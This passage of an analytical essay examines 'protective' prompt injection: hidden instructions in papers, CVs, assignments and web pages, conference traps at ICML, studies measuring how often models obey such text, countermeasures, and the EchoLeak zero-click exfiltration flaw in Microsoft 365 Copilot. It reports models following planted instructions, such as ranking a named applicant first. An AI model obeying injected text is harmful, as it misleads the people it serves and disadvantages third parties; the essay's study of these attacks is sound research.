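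Authors have less power than the anonymous reviewers who judge them, and these authors were writing in their own papers. Neither point strengthens their case much, because they asked for a better verdict, hid the request from the editor, and took an advantage over authors competing for the same places. Their case would have been stronger if they had openly stated that they didn't consent to an AI review.

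### Traps for reviewers and students

ICML's statement allows hidden text if its purpose is to detect AI use, and in 2026 the conference planted some itself, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. One review policy banned language models completely, and the other permitted them for limited purposes. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban. The organisers then put a hidden instruction in every paper, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review.

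For each paper, they drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews written under the ban. A person also checked every match in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text. These checks found 795 offending reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reviewing in connection with their own papers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers concerned, about 2 per cent of all submissions.

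This is the kind of trap Lin had in mind, since the phrases neither help nor harm the paper. But the conference is the stronger party, and it put the text in other people's work. The conference's best argument is that it was acting for authors, who can't check how a reviewer handles their papers. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planted similar text in 2026 to enforce its rule against uploading papers to chatbots, since uploading them breaches the authors' confidentiality.

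The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, noticed the hidden text in a paper he was reviewing, assumed that its authors were trying to cheat, and rejected it. He withdrew the accusation only when he found the same thing in a second paper. The organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but that doesn't reach reviewers who never contact them. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, discovered the text in the organisers' version of her own paper.

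Auer's deeper objection is that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages a system that depends on trust. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says that researchers gave the trap "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. ICML has the stronger case on deception, because its reviewers had agreed to the ban and the method was publicly known for nearly the whole review period. The harm to a rejected paper's co-authors is harder to justify, since they may have known nothing about the review.

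Teachers have used the same method with less precision. Will Teague, a historian at Angelo State University in Texas, hid a request for a Marxist perspective in an essay assignment about a rebellion of enslaved people in Virginia. In an interview carried by NHPR's *To AI or not to AI?* (2025), Teague said that 33 of the 122 essays came back Marxist. He then gave everyone 48 hours to confess, without revealing whom he had caught, and 14 more students did, bringing the total to 39 per cent. At Alcorn State University in Mississippi, Jason Gibson hid the word "Madagascar" in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution and the digital age. AfroTech quotes Gibson as saying that 32 of 35 students failed part of the exam as a result. Oswalt and Williams report for the local station WAPT that he doesn't intend to use the method again.

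These traps can also catch students who never used a chatbot. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* points out that the software that reads text aloud to blind students also reads hidden text, and that students who change fonts and colours to make reading easier may see it on the screen. To them it looks like part of the assignment. A blind student who followed Teague's hidden sentence would have written exactly the essay he was searching for. The guidance also rejects asking disabled students to come forward, because some would rather not disclose a disability and others may need the software unexpectedly, even in the middle of a quiz.

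Gibson's stray word is better evidence than Teague's sentence, since few students would think an essay on industrialisation needed to mention Madagascar. ICML's random phrases are better evidence still. But even a perfectly accurate trap would help a stronger party enforce its rules. A teacher who can no longer rely on it can still have students write in the classroom.

### Job applicants

Job applicants are the hardest case. They are weaker than the employers who screen them, and many seem to have tried hiding text in their CVs. *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters* (Paoli, 2025) reports a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring platform, in which 41 per cent of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to it. Greenhouse itself estimates that 1 per cent of the CVs it processed in the first half of that year contained hidden text, according to *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes.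 Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times report that The Star reprinted. ManpowerGroup, the largest American staffing firm, detects hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scans with AI, or 100,000 a year.

The figures differ partly because the survey counts anyone who has ever tried it, while the companies count individual CVs and only know about the text they detect. ManpowerGroup's figure may also include invisible keywords, an older trick that doesn't give a model any instructions. Even so, the gap between 41 per cent and 1 per cent is hard to explain, and some respondents may have understood the question loosely.

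Applicants defend the practice as fair. Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, said, "If it's OK for them, then surely it's OK for me." Tom Oliver, then 23, said recruiters' AI had kept his applications from reaching a human, and added, "You just need that first chance." Only 8 per cent of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey thought AI screening made hiring fairer. One graduate told the Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden praise, and eventually a job. She applied to different employers at different times, so the praise may not explain the improvement.

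Recruiters disagree about hidden text. Natalie Park, who hires for a software company, rejects anyone whose hidden text she finds, because she wants candidates to present themselves honestly. Oliver didn't get the job, and Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found his text, said that some managers see "a stroke of genius" and others see deceit.

The argument from fairness leaves out the other applicants. Suppose 200 people apply and the software passes the top ten to a recruiter. If a hidden line lifts someone from fortieth place into the top ten, the person who was tenth loses the chance of an interview. That person had no more power over the employer than the one who cheated, and will probably never find out what happened. If everyone hid the same line, the advantage would cancel out, but people who didn't know the trick or refused to use it would be worse off. The employer's screening might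 become a little less accurate, but most of the harm would fall on people in the same weak position as the injector.

A more persuasive defence starts from unfair screening. If the software marks people down for an irrelevant reason, such as a year spent caring for a parent, an applicant who cancels that penalty isn't taking anything undeserved. The person in tenth place was only there because of the software's mistake. This is a good argument for some possible injections, and it's why reasonable people can disagree about whether applicants seek an unearned gain. But applicants rarely know why the software scored them as it did, and the lines they plant aren't limited to correcting errors. The Times describes one that told the model always to rank an applicant named Adrian first. That request would benefit Adrian just as much if the screening were perfectly fair, and it affects all the other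 applicants too.

Lin's approach to authors also applies to Oliver. He said he wanted a human to read his application, but his hidden line told the model to call him exceptionally well qualified. If he had openly asked for a person to review his CV before any rejection, he would have had a much stronger claim to be protecting himself. That request would still have taken some of the employer's time, and it might have put him ahead of others if the recruiter had time for only a few CVs. But he would have been asking for a fair hearing, which every applicant could have without making the others' applications worse.

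### Weaker than whom?

Each of these people can be weak in one situation and strong in another. Alice can be a data subject when the broker's model reads her posts and a user when her own assistant reads the web. Three-quarters of the job seekers in Greenhouse's survey use AI to polish their applications, so many of the people whom employers' models screen also use models themselves.

At ICML, some people were in both positions. The 398 reviewers whose papers the conference rejected were also authors, so the trap that caught them as reviewers also protected their interest in getting careful human reviews of their own work.

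Securelist found another mixed case on freelance websites, where clients plant instructions in their advertisements to expose bots that reply. One client asked any AI to reply like a pirate. A client who has to sort through hundreds of automated replies resembles the users who expose bots on X. But the client also decides who gets paid, and a freelancer who uses an AI assistant to write in a second language could lose work because of a trap meant for spammers.

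The person harmed by a prompt injection is often not the AI developer. When a planted line misleads a shopping assistant, the shopper buys the wrong thing, and when it changes the order of a pile of CVs, another applicant misses an interview. In Language Log's *Prompt Injections into ChatGPT*, from December 2023, an anonymous contributor calls prompt injection "a kind of guerilla warfare" against AI companies and compares the contest to David and Goliath. That comparison fits Eye Security, as a small firm defending its files against much larger ones, but it leaves out the shopper and the applicant, who are not strong parties either.

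For the same reason, a developer couldn't draw up a list of weaker people and train models to obey them. Alice would belong on the list as a forum member, but not when she plants praise for her own seedling stall. The text that the model reads is often missing the facts that decide these cases, such as who else has applied for the job or what a reviewer agreed to.

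## Whether protective injection works, and how much of it remains

Hardening can take away only as much protection as Alice's line on the gardening forum would otherwise have given her. In 2024, two groups of researchers showed that text added to protect people's information could defeat the leading models of the day. Instructions that people have put on real websites seem much less effective against newer models, but the experiments differ too much to show how much of the drop is due to hardening.

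### Blocking inferences about a person

*Data Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Agnew, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested short passages that people could add to their own writing to stop a model from drawing conclusions from it. Three models were used to produce the passages automatically. A writer model composed a passage meant to distract a model reading the text with an unrelated, harmless task. An attacker model, in the broker's position, tried to extract a personal detail from the text containing the passage. A judge model compared the attacker's answer with the one it gave without the passage, and rated the difference from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 7, the program tried another passage. Finding one that worked took fewer than 20 queries to the attacker model, less than a minute and less than five US cents.

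The tests used 75 invented Reddit profiles, 75 Wikipedia biographies and 75 sets of news articles. They used two models to read these texts, GPT-4o, then among the strongest commercial models, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small *open-weight* model. Open-weight means that the developer, in this case Meta, has published the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) so that anyone can run or alter it. Agnew and colleagues also gave the attacker eleven countermeasures, such as rewording the text before reading it, repeating the question afterwards, or running a detector that deletes suspicious sentences.

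| Task in Agnew and colleagues' tests | Model | Success without the passage | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer gender, birth date and location from a Reddit profile | GPT-4o | 40% | Near 0% in most tests |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | Near 0% in most tests |
| Answer a question from five news articles | GPT-4o | 80% | Under 20% with many countermeasures, never above 50% |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 0% |

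The Reddit result is less impressive than it sounds because the models weren't very good at that task to begin with. Llama got nine in ten details wrong even without a passage, so adding one could prevent little. GPT-4o's 40 per cent is a better baseline, although with only 75 profiles it could be off by about 11 points either way. The news articles are a stronger test because GPT-4o could usually answer those questions without the passages and usually couldn't with them.

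The countermeasures helped the attacker in some cases. On the Reddit profiles, a detector called Prompt Guard defeated the protective passages about a quarter of the time. It also deleted some of the genuine text, which made the attacker fail about 20 per cent more often. On the Wikipedia biographies, three of the eleven countermeasures restored much of the attacker's performance, but performance stayed more than 15 per cent below normal.

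The headline figures also overstate how well the method would work for Alice. The program had already discarded every passage that failed against the model being tested, so a high score against that model was close to guaranteed, at least with no countermeasures. Alice couldn't screen her line this way because she doesn't know which model the broker uses, and she would probably want to write one line and reuse it. When Agnew and colleagues moved a passage to a text it wasn't made for, it stopped GPT-4o about 75 per cent of the time. When they also used the small Llama model to develop the passage, the figure was about 50 per cent. These figures are a better guide to what Alice could have expected in 2024, but they still assume that she used a program to write her line. Agnew and colleagues didn't test a plain request in a person's own words, which might have done better or worse.

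They don't promise security. They compare their passages to paywalls and ad blockers, which deter many people even though a determined person can get around them. They argue that people are entitled to this kind of resistance.

### Hiding contact details

Alice never posts her income, so the broker has to infer it. But many people publish an email address or phone number, and a scammer who collects thousands of these can send each person a convincing message. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) studied this simpler problem of copying details already on the page in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*. They tested ten models on 100 invented profiles, 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 pages about each of three groups: celebrities, nineteenth-century American physicians and computer science professors. GPT-4 extracted every email address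 and 98 per cent of phone numbers from the invented profiles.

People have long tried to hide email addresses from automated collectors. About a third of the professors spelled out the symbols, writing "AT" for the @ sign, and GPT-4 recovered 97 per cent of these addresses. Another third put the address behind a link, and GPT-4 recovered all of them. A few replaced part of the address with a phrase such as "my last name", which worked slightly better, but GPT-4 still recovered 80 per cent.

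Liu and colleagues then added false details to the invented profiles, with an instruction to use them instead of the real ones. Human visitors couldn't see the addition. The table gives the percentage of real email addresses that each method still found. Pattern matching, an older technique, searches for anything shaped like an address without using a language model.

| How the profile protected the address | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Flan-UL2 | Pattern matching |
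|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Symbols spelled out | 98% | 94% | 96% | 99% | 0% |
| Address behind a link | 99% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Placeholder for the name | 81% | 67% | 85% | 98% | 0% |
| Injected instruction | 0% | 5% | 1% | 54% | 99% |

The injection beat the older tricks by a wide margin against every model. GPT-4 also scored zero on the seven other kinds of detail Liu and colleagues tried to protect, including names, postal addresses and jobs. Flan-UL2, an open-weight model from Google, was the most resistant to the injection, still finding more than half of the email addresses. Liu and colleagues attribute the injection's success to the models' skill at following instructions, which may be why it worked so well on GPT-4.

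The injection didn't affect pattern matching, which doesn't follow instructions. Anyone who wanted only email addresses could use this decades-old method, which works about as well as a language model. Combining the injection with a placeholder stopped every method in the test, but visitors had to reconstruct the address. Nobody can find Alice's income by pattern matching, so an injection that stops language models would be more useful to her than to someone hiding an email address.

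The evidence that protective injection works against a broker who uses countermeasures is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. They tested seven countermeasures on Google's PaLM 2 and concluded that these had limited effect, citing one that raised the recovery of email addresses from 0 to 22 per cent. But when they marked the beginning and end of the profile with a random string of characters, PaLM 2 recovered 48 per cent of the email addresses and 36 per cent of the phone numbers. An attacker could use this countermeasure on every profile without losing accuracy, since PaLM 2 still found 99 per cent of both in unprotected ones.

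An attacker could also give the model a screenshot of the page, which wouldn't show text hidden from human visitors, or hire people to extract the details. Liu and colleagues estimate that extracting one detail from one profile cost $0.009 with GPT-4 and $0.011 with online workers earning about two dollars an hour. At those prices, an injection that defeated GPT-4 completely would have raised the attacker's costs by less than a quarter. Working out Alice's age from years of remarks about frost and buses would take a person much longer than copying a phone number, so the broker would find it harder to switch to human labour.

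### Protective instructions on real websites

Protective injection that works in the laboratory helps only the people who use it. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 instructions, so the practice exists but is rare, even allowing for what the search missed. Of these instructions, 4,093 were meant to protect data, including 2,141 that concerned personal information and 2,051 that concerned copyright. Another 3,096 were meant to identify AI bots. The largest category, with 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt whatever was reading the page, mostly by making it produce garbage. The categories add up to more than the total because many instructions had several purposes.

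Few of these look much like Alice's line. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent tried to replace the model's task, and that about half neither stated a clear rule about access nor steered the model towards better behaviour. They describe the practice as a source of friction more than a means of control. A site owner who makes a model print random numbers may well stop it from copying a biography, but this resembles the Brazilian artist's random French more than a request to leave one thing out.

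The figures are also weaker evidence of how many people object than they seem. 54 wordings account for 95 per cent of the instructions, which suggests that many site owners copied a line from elsewhere or used the same one across many pages. The instructions about personal information were more widely spread, though, appearing on 1,501 hosts (roughly, separate sites), compared with 357 for those about copyright.

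Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages from a year earlier, and about two-thirds of the copies they found already contained an instruction. Someone who added a line in 2024 and forgot about it now relies on wording chosen for that year's models, while developers have trained new models to resist it.

### How often models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 different instructions at random, took one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, ranging from bare text to everything the web server had sent, for 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

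The last column below multiplies each group's rate by the 4,093 data protection instructions. The result is the number of instructions we would expect to take effect if a model from that group read each one once. For closed models, 0.6 per cent of 4,093 is about 25.

| Models | Followed the instruction | Pointed it out | Gave no usable answer | Expected to work, out of 4,093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
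| Small open-weight | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% | 172 |
| Medium open-weight | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% | 25 |
| Large open-weight | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 49 |
| Closed | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% | 25 |

The closed models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The small models had up to 8 billion parameters and can run on modest hardware.

These estimates are only illustrative. Khodayari and colleagues didn't measure success separately for each purpose, and their 100 instructions included attacks and product promotion as well as data protection. A request to withhold something might work more or less often than an order to print nonsense. The closed models' rate also rests on five successes in 800 trials, and three more would have raised the estimate from 25 to about 41. Many of the 4,093 are copies of one another, so the real number could be much higher or lower depending on whether the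 most common wordings worked.

The format of the page mattered too. Models followed 3.9 per cent of the instructions when they received bare text, 1.1 per cent when they received the page's code, and 0.2 per cent when they received the server's full response. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because the code, unlike bare text, shows the model that someone has hidden the instruction from human readers. But the two longer formats also overwhelmed some of the models, which produced no usable answer in 20 to 26 per cent of those trials. Those failures aren't evidence that the models resisted the instructions.

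A broker would probably feed in Alice's posts as bare text, so the success rates for bare text are the most relevant to her. They were 8 per cent for the small models and between 2.4 and 3.4 per cent for the other groups. At those rates, about 327 of the 4,093 instructions would work on small models and roughly 100 to 140 on the others. These counts are probably too high, because about half of all the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found were in technical data that accompanies a page, which a bare-text version leaves out.

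Khodayari and colleagues point out that low success rates can still matter when many models read the same page. This holds for an attacker, since a stranger who plants a line to steal email may profit if one assistant in a hundred obeys it. Alice, however, needs every broker's model to obey her line, because one that ignores it is enough to expose her secret. Suppose five brokers read her posts, and her line has the same independent chance of stopping each of them. At the 75 per cent that Agnew and colleagues measured on new texts, it would stop all five about 24 per cent of the time. At 4.2 per cent, the chance would be about one in eight million. These numbers are too pessimistic, because brokers who used the same model would tend to succeed or fail together, but a line that works only occasionally still gives her very little protection.

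People trying to expose bots are in a position more like the attacker's. Someone who suspects an account on X can keep trying, and one absurd answer is enough to show that it is a bot. If models follow 1 per cent of such requests, this remains a poor way to catch any particular bot, but an operator who runs thousands of accounts will lose some of them.

### Why the drop isn't a measure of hardening

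Injection succeeded almost every time in the 2024 experiment and 0.6 per cent of the time in the 2026 one. Developers put a lot of work into resisting injection between the two, but results from one model tested in both suggest that this work doesn't explain the whole difference.

That model is Llama 3.1 8B. In 2024, the passages that Agnew and colleagues generated cut its accuracy on the news questions from 35 per cent to zero. In 2026, it was one of three small models that together followed 50 instructions in 1,200 trials. Even if Llama followed all 50, that would be only 12.5 per cent of its own 400 trials. Hardening can't explain the large gap between the two results, because a published version of a model doesn't change.

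The gap arises partly because Agnew and colleagues generated their messages by trial and error against a particular model, while most site owners seem to have copied a stock phrase. The tasks also differed, with one study using page summaries and the other using questions about details such as someone's birth date. Finally, Agnew and colleagues counted every time the attacker failed to get the answer, even if the model was only confused, which would be good enough for Alice. Khodayari and colleagues counted only the times a model followed the instruction.

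There is still some reason to think hardening has made a difference. In 2024, GPT-4 was the strongest model Liu and colleagues tested, and their injection fooled it every time. In 2026, the weakest models were the most likely to obey. We would expect this if developers had hardened their better models in the meantime, and the gains Guo and colleagues measured at OpenAI are more direct evidence of the same thing. But stronger models may also be better at recognising that a strange sentence on a web page isn't part of their task. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the 2024 passages on current models and also develop new passages against those models.

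Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the second half of that experiment in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They reworded people's comments to remove revealing details, then added text tailored to make a model refuse to guess the writer's personal attributes. On open-weight models, the accuracy of these guesses fell from around 50 per cent to below 5 per cent. This suggests that purpose-built text can still be very effective, although the rewording caused part of the drop and the open-weight models they list, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are no longer recent. Some models, including Qwen, refused and then gave the answer anyway, so for those the researchers used text that led the model to a wrong answer.

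Their full method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can get these by running an open-weight model, but Yan and colleagues could apply only the rewording to closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Alice could therefore use the full method to tailor her line to a model she can download, but not to a closed one that the broker rents from a company.

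### A successful case outside the laboratory

Hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews at ICML in 2026, which is good evidence that they can still work in ordinary use. Agarwal and colleagues say the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, who gave a chatbot the paper and pasted its answer straight into the form. ICML's Nihar Shah told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible".

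Nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot against the rules, so the 795 cases don't give a success rate to compare with Khodayari and colleagues' 0.6 per cent. But the trap had an advantage over Alice's line, which asks the broker's model to leave out what the broker wants. A model could add two phrases to a review and still do everything the reviewer had asked, and such a request can still be followed under the ranking procedure that Guo and colleagues describe.

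If this explanation is right, hardening should do less damage to injections that only expose a model than to injections that stop it from working. That would require hardening to stop short of the stricter rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which also rules out additions that only expose a model. ICML's reviewers also had no reason to look for the trap unless they had heard about it, while a broker who processes millions of posts can afford to check for objections and remove them.

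### The broker chooses the model

Both 2024 studies assume that the attacker can pick any model, either by renting access to a closed one or by running an open-weight one. An average success rate therefore overstates Alice's protection. If her line stops nine of the ten models that could do the job, a broker who knows this will use the tenth. Against a broker who tests the suitable models, her line works only as often as it does on the model least likely to follow it.

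In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, medium-sized open-weight models followed planted instructions as rarely as closed models did, at a rate of 0.6 per cent. A broker who wanted to avoid a closed model's usage rules could therefore run one of the open-weight models privately and still ignore nearly everyone who objects.

The small models were the easiest to influence, but they may also be the least useful for profiling. In 2024, Llama 3.1 8B got 10 per cent of the Reddit details right with no protection, a quarter of GPT-4o's score. If that pattern holds for newer models, Alice's line is most likely to work on the models that would have guessed badly anyway. Small models have improved, though, so it may not hold.

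Open-weight models favour her in one respect, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can replace it overnight. A line that defeats a published model will keep defeating unaltered copies of it for as long as people use them. Brokers who set up a cheap system in 2024 and never updated it may still be vulnerable. But this depends on their neglect, and they can switch models whenever they notice the blanks in their files.

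Many people who process other people's data are less careful in choosing a model than the determined broker. An office worker who pastes a document into whichever assistant the company provides hasn't compared models for resistance to injection, and the reviewers whom ICML caught hadn't either. Protective injection can work on people like this if their default model obeys it, and most of them will never find out that another model would have ignored it. Hardening the popular default models could therefore remove protection against careless users, even though that protection never worked against determined ones.

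### When a model reports the author

A model that refuses to follow Alice's line may tell the broker about it. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, the closed models flagged the planted instruction 201 times and followed it 5 times. At those rates, they would flag about 1,000 of the 4,093 data protection instructions and follow about 25 if they read each one once. The small open-weight models flagged and followed instructions about equally often.

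In six trials, a model flagged an instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German. The warning can also help the instruction's author by letting a considerate operator know that the author objects.

But the warning may describe Alice as an attacker. Liu and colleagues didn't test detection because, they argued, an attacker who knows a profile contains false details still can't tell which ones are real. That doesn't help Alice, who added a request but no false details. Once the broker's model points out her line, the broker can delete it, run the posts again, and note in her file that she tried to interfere.

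Authors who hide their instructions are the most likely to be suspected. About 87 per cent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to human visitors, and the researchers suggest treating invisibility as a sign of injection. A site owner may have hidden a protective line to avoid confusing readers, but a detector would not be able to tell it from a line that steals passwords. People can make the same mistake, as Sören Auer did when he took the NeurIPS trap for an author's trick. Unlike a filter that looks only for hidden commands, though, a person can correct the mistake after learning the context.

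Agnew and colleagues saw this danger and wanted their passages to be hard to notice, partly so that nobody could punish people for using them. They concede that anyone who knows about prompt injection would recognise the passages at once. Alice writes openly, which may be her best defence against looking like an attacker, but an open objection is also the easiest kind for a broker to find and remove.

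Research on injection can also make protective lines less effective. Khodayari and colleagues shared the instructions they found with the companies whose models they tested and with firms that build filters for AI systems, and published them with the website addresses removed. The collection includes both the attacks and the 4,093 data protection instructions. They also advise developers to concentrate on the most common wordings, since blocking a few dozen would stop most of the injected instructions on the web. A site owner who copied a popular protective line has therefore probably chosen one of the first that developers will train models to ignore.

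## Whether the loss of protective injection counts against hardening

Even a line that seldom works is worth something to Alice, so developers take something from her when they train models to ignore it. The case for counting that loss against hardening has four premises:

1. Hardening removes a means of resistance.
2. Weaker parties use that means legitimately.
3. They have no adequate substitute for it.
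4. Those who harden models therefore owe them something, which might be restraint, conditions on who gets a hardened model, or a replacement.

Much of the reasoning behind these premises is older than today's language models and comes from writing about surveillance and facial recognition.

### Resisting a system from outside

In *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, the technology scholars Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum argue that refusing to hand over data isn't practical when so many essential transactions require it. People can instead use *obfuscation*, which means producing misleading, false or ambiguous data to confuse the collector, or to make the good data slower and more expensive to pick out. For example, friends might swap the SIM cards in their phones so that the phone company's records mix up their movements. Obfuscation can be worthwhile even if the collector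 gets the data in the end. *Remain in light*, a review of the pair's book on the tactic, quotes them on the value of "adding to the cost, trouble, and difficulty of doing the looking".

A company that tried to be fair might seem to make such tactics unnecessary. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, explain why it might not. Suppose a company chooses its settings to suit both itself and the people it believes it affects, and call the result θ\*. Let B be the true benefit to everyone affected, and θ° the settings the company would have chosen if it had known B. The effect of its mistake is

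```
ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)
```

and a negative number means that other people bear a cost the company didn't take into account.

Suppose a data broker can sell either full profiles of the forum's members or only their home towns. Full profiles earn the broker 10, benefit its clients by 4 and harm the members by 9. Home towns earn it 8, benefit the clients by 3 and harm the members by 1. A broker that thinks only of its clients compares 4 with 3 and sells full profiles. If it also counted the members, it would compare −5 with 2 and sell only the home towns. ΔB is −5 − 2, or −7, although the broker meant no harm. Kulynych and colleagues point out that companies often know what their users want but have no measure of what happens to anyone else.

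They therefore propose tools that affected people can use without the company's cooperation to correct a harm, shift it or expose it. Their case studies cover credit scores and road congestion caused by navigation apps. Shifting a harm is the most troubling option, because residents who divert an app's traffic from their own street may send it down the next one. A job applicant who hides praise in a CV shifts harm to other applicants in much the same way.

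*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) applies similar reasoning to security research. Securing a system against attack also makes it harder to resist for the people its owner uses it on. The paper's example is facial recognition, because employers, landlords and police usually use it on people with less power, who may have no way to opt out. Clearview AI, which built a face search tool from photographs on the public internet, told people who wanted to opt out to send it an image of their government identification. A facial recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so an improvement that helps it identify the robber also helps it identify the protester.

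Albert and colleagues also find legitimate uses for other attacks. Some let an outsider work out whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data, which could help a person decide whether to sue. Others let an outsider extract enough of a lender's model to check whether it relies on race or gender.

### What hardening takes away

Agnew and colleagues, following Brunton and Nissenbaum, argue that even unreliable planted instructions let people raise costs, register protest, cause delay and get temporary cover while pressure builds for regulation. Hardening could therefore still remove something useful, even though current models follow few of the instructions that people have planted on websites and a determined broker can pick a model that follows almost none.

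Some of these benefits would survive hardening. Alice can still protest, and a model that reports her line may bring it to someone who cares. She never made the broker's work much harder, because the broker can easily filter out such lines. She does lose the temporary cover, which worked mostly against careless operators who use whichever model is available. People who expose bots may lose more, since one success in many attempts was enough for them. So hardening removes a means of resistance, but a smaller one than the writing on obfuscation might suggest.

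Albert and colleagues also worry about what happens after hardening. In their scenario, a state uses facial recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks. The state adopts software that can recognize partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse it. The state defends against the clothing, and the protesters print special glasses. Finally, the state gives up on facial recognition and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which is more invasive.

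A broker could escalate in the same way. If planted lines made forum posts too difficult to process, the broker might buy records of Alice's purchases or movements instead. But in the protest scenario, the state turns to iris recognition because the protesters keep succeeding. If its defence against masks had been good enough, it would have had no reason to try another method. Both sides contribute to the escalation, so it is also a reason for protesters not to rely too heavily on exploits.

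### Whether the use is legitimate

Agnew and colleagues think it is right to make an AI system resistible when the people who run it clearly have more power than the people it affects, and those affected want to protect themselves from harm. They also argue that consent depends in practice on the ability to resist. Where the law is weak or absent, resistance limits what the stronger party can do. An employer can't cut wages too far, for example, because workers will strike, leave or steal. By the same reasoning, the broker will care whether Alice agrees to profiling only if it faces some consequence for ignoring her.

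This is a good explanation of why consent needs enforcement, but it doesn't follow that an exploit should provide it. A fine, or a developer's refusal to serve the broker, would also penalize the broker for ignoring Alice.

Deception is a more serious problem for obfuscation in general than for Alice's request. Brunton and Nissenbaum's definition of obfuscation includes false data, which can hurt people other than the collector. If a planted line led the broker to record an income that Alice doesn't have, a landlord who bought her file might choose her over a tenant who could pay the rent. Leaving out the estimate, as Alice asks, misleads nobody, so her request is easier to defend than a method that makes the model give a wrong answer.

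Protective text can also get in the way of other readers. The University of Oregon's warning about hidden text in assignments also applies to forum posts. Agnew and colleagues' program inserts its passage at a random point in the writing, so a blind person listening to the post would hear an irrelevant question in the middle of a story about frost. Someone who depends on AI summaries might not get one. The blog post *self-sabotage against llms* adds that people could use such tactics against groups that the tactics' supporters belong to or like. Alice can avoid most of these problems by putting one short, visible line at the end of her post, but making the line less disruptive for readers also makes it easier to strip out.

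Agnew and colleagues accept that people with "reprehensible views" can use resistance too, but argue that their passages, unlike jailbreaks, don't enable unsafe behaviour by a model. Text that stops a model from judging something sometimes can. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found websites with planted instructions meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Like the text that described the malware to scanners as harmless, these instructions concern only their author's own work, but if the review is meant to protect the public from scams, disabling it puts other people at risk.

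Alice's own use is still legitimate, because her request is open, honest and confined to her own information. Some other people's uses are legitimate for the same reasons. But that doesn't settle whether prompt injection should stay available to everyone else.

### The lack of a substitute

If Alice can't use a planted line to keep the broker from profiling her, she could stop posting, or encrypt her posts so that only people she trusts could read them. Agnew and colleagues object that an attacker who forces people out of public discussion still gains something, and that silencing people is often the aim of harassment and surveillance. They expect little help from companies that profit from the harm, and they think legislation moves too slowly. The people most exposed to harm also often have the least access to regulators, journalists and politicians.

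*Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls obfuscation "at most a second-best kind of privacy". The best kind would come from rules and design that make the processing of personal data safe. This is also a fair criticism of planted instructions, because Alice's line protects only Alice, and only from some models. A rule that forbids the profiling would protect every member of the forum, including those who have never heard of prompt injection.

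But people need the second-best kind because they don't have the best. According to Zuckerman's account of a talk Nissenbaum gave at MIT, the starting point was that people want to resist unjust data collection but can't do so within the systems themselves. OpenAI's privacy rule might forbid the broker's estimates, but Alice can't invoke it, and OpenAI, which would have to enforce it, is the broker's supplier. If the broker runs an open-weight model on its own computers, Alice may have no supplier to appeal to.

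The lack of a substitute is more serious for some people in this position than for others. A user of X who suspects that an opponent is a bot can block the account, but Alice can't block a broker she has never heard of. The premise holds for people like her, but it supports building a substitute at least as strongly as keeping the exploit, which was a poor protection to begin with.

### The same weakness serves thieves

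The biggest problem for the argument is that nobody can leave the weakness in place for Alice alone, because a model that obeys her will also obey people who want to rob her. Willison, commenting on a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant in June 2025, said the "original sin" of prompt injection is that models can't consider the source of the text they are processing.

Researchers at Aim Security named that flaw EchoLeak. The assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, could read an employee's emails and files to answer questions about them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential material by sending the employee a single email. The leak happened the next time Copilot drew on that email to answer a question, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security demonstrated the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft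 deployed a fix in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

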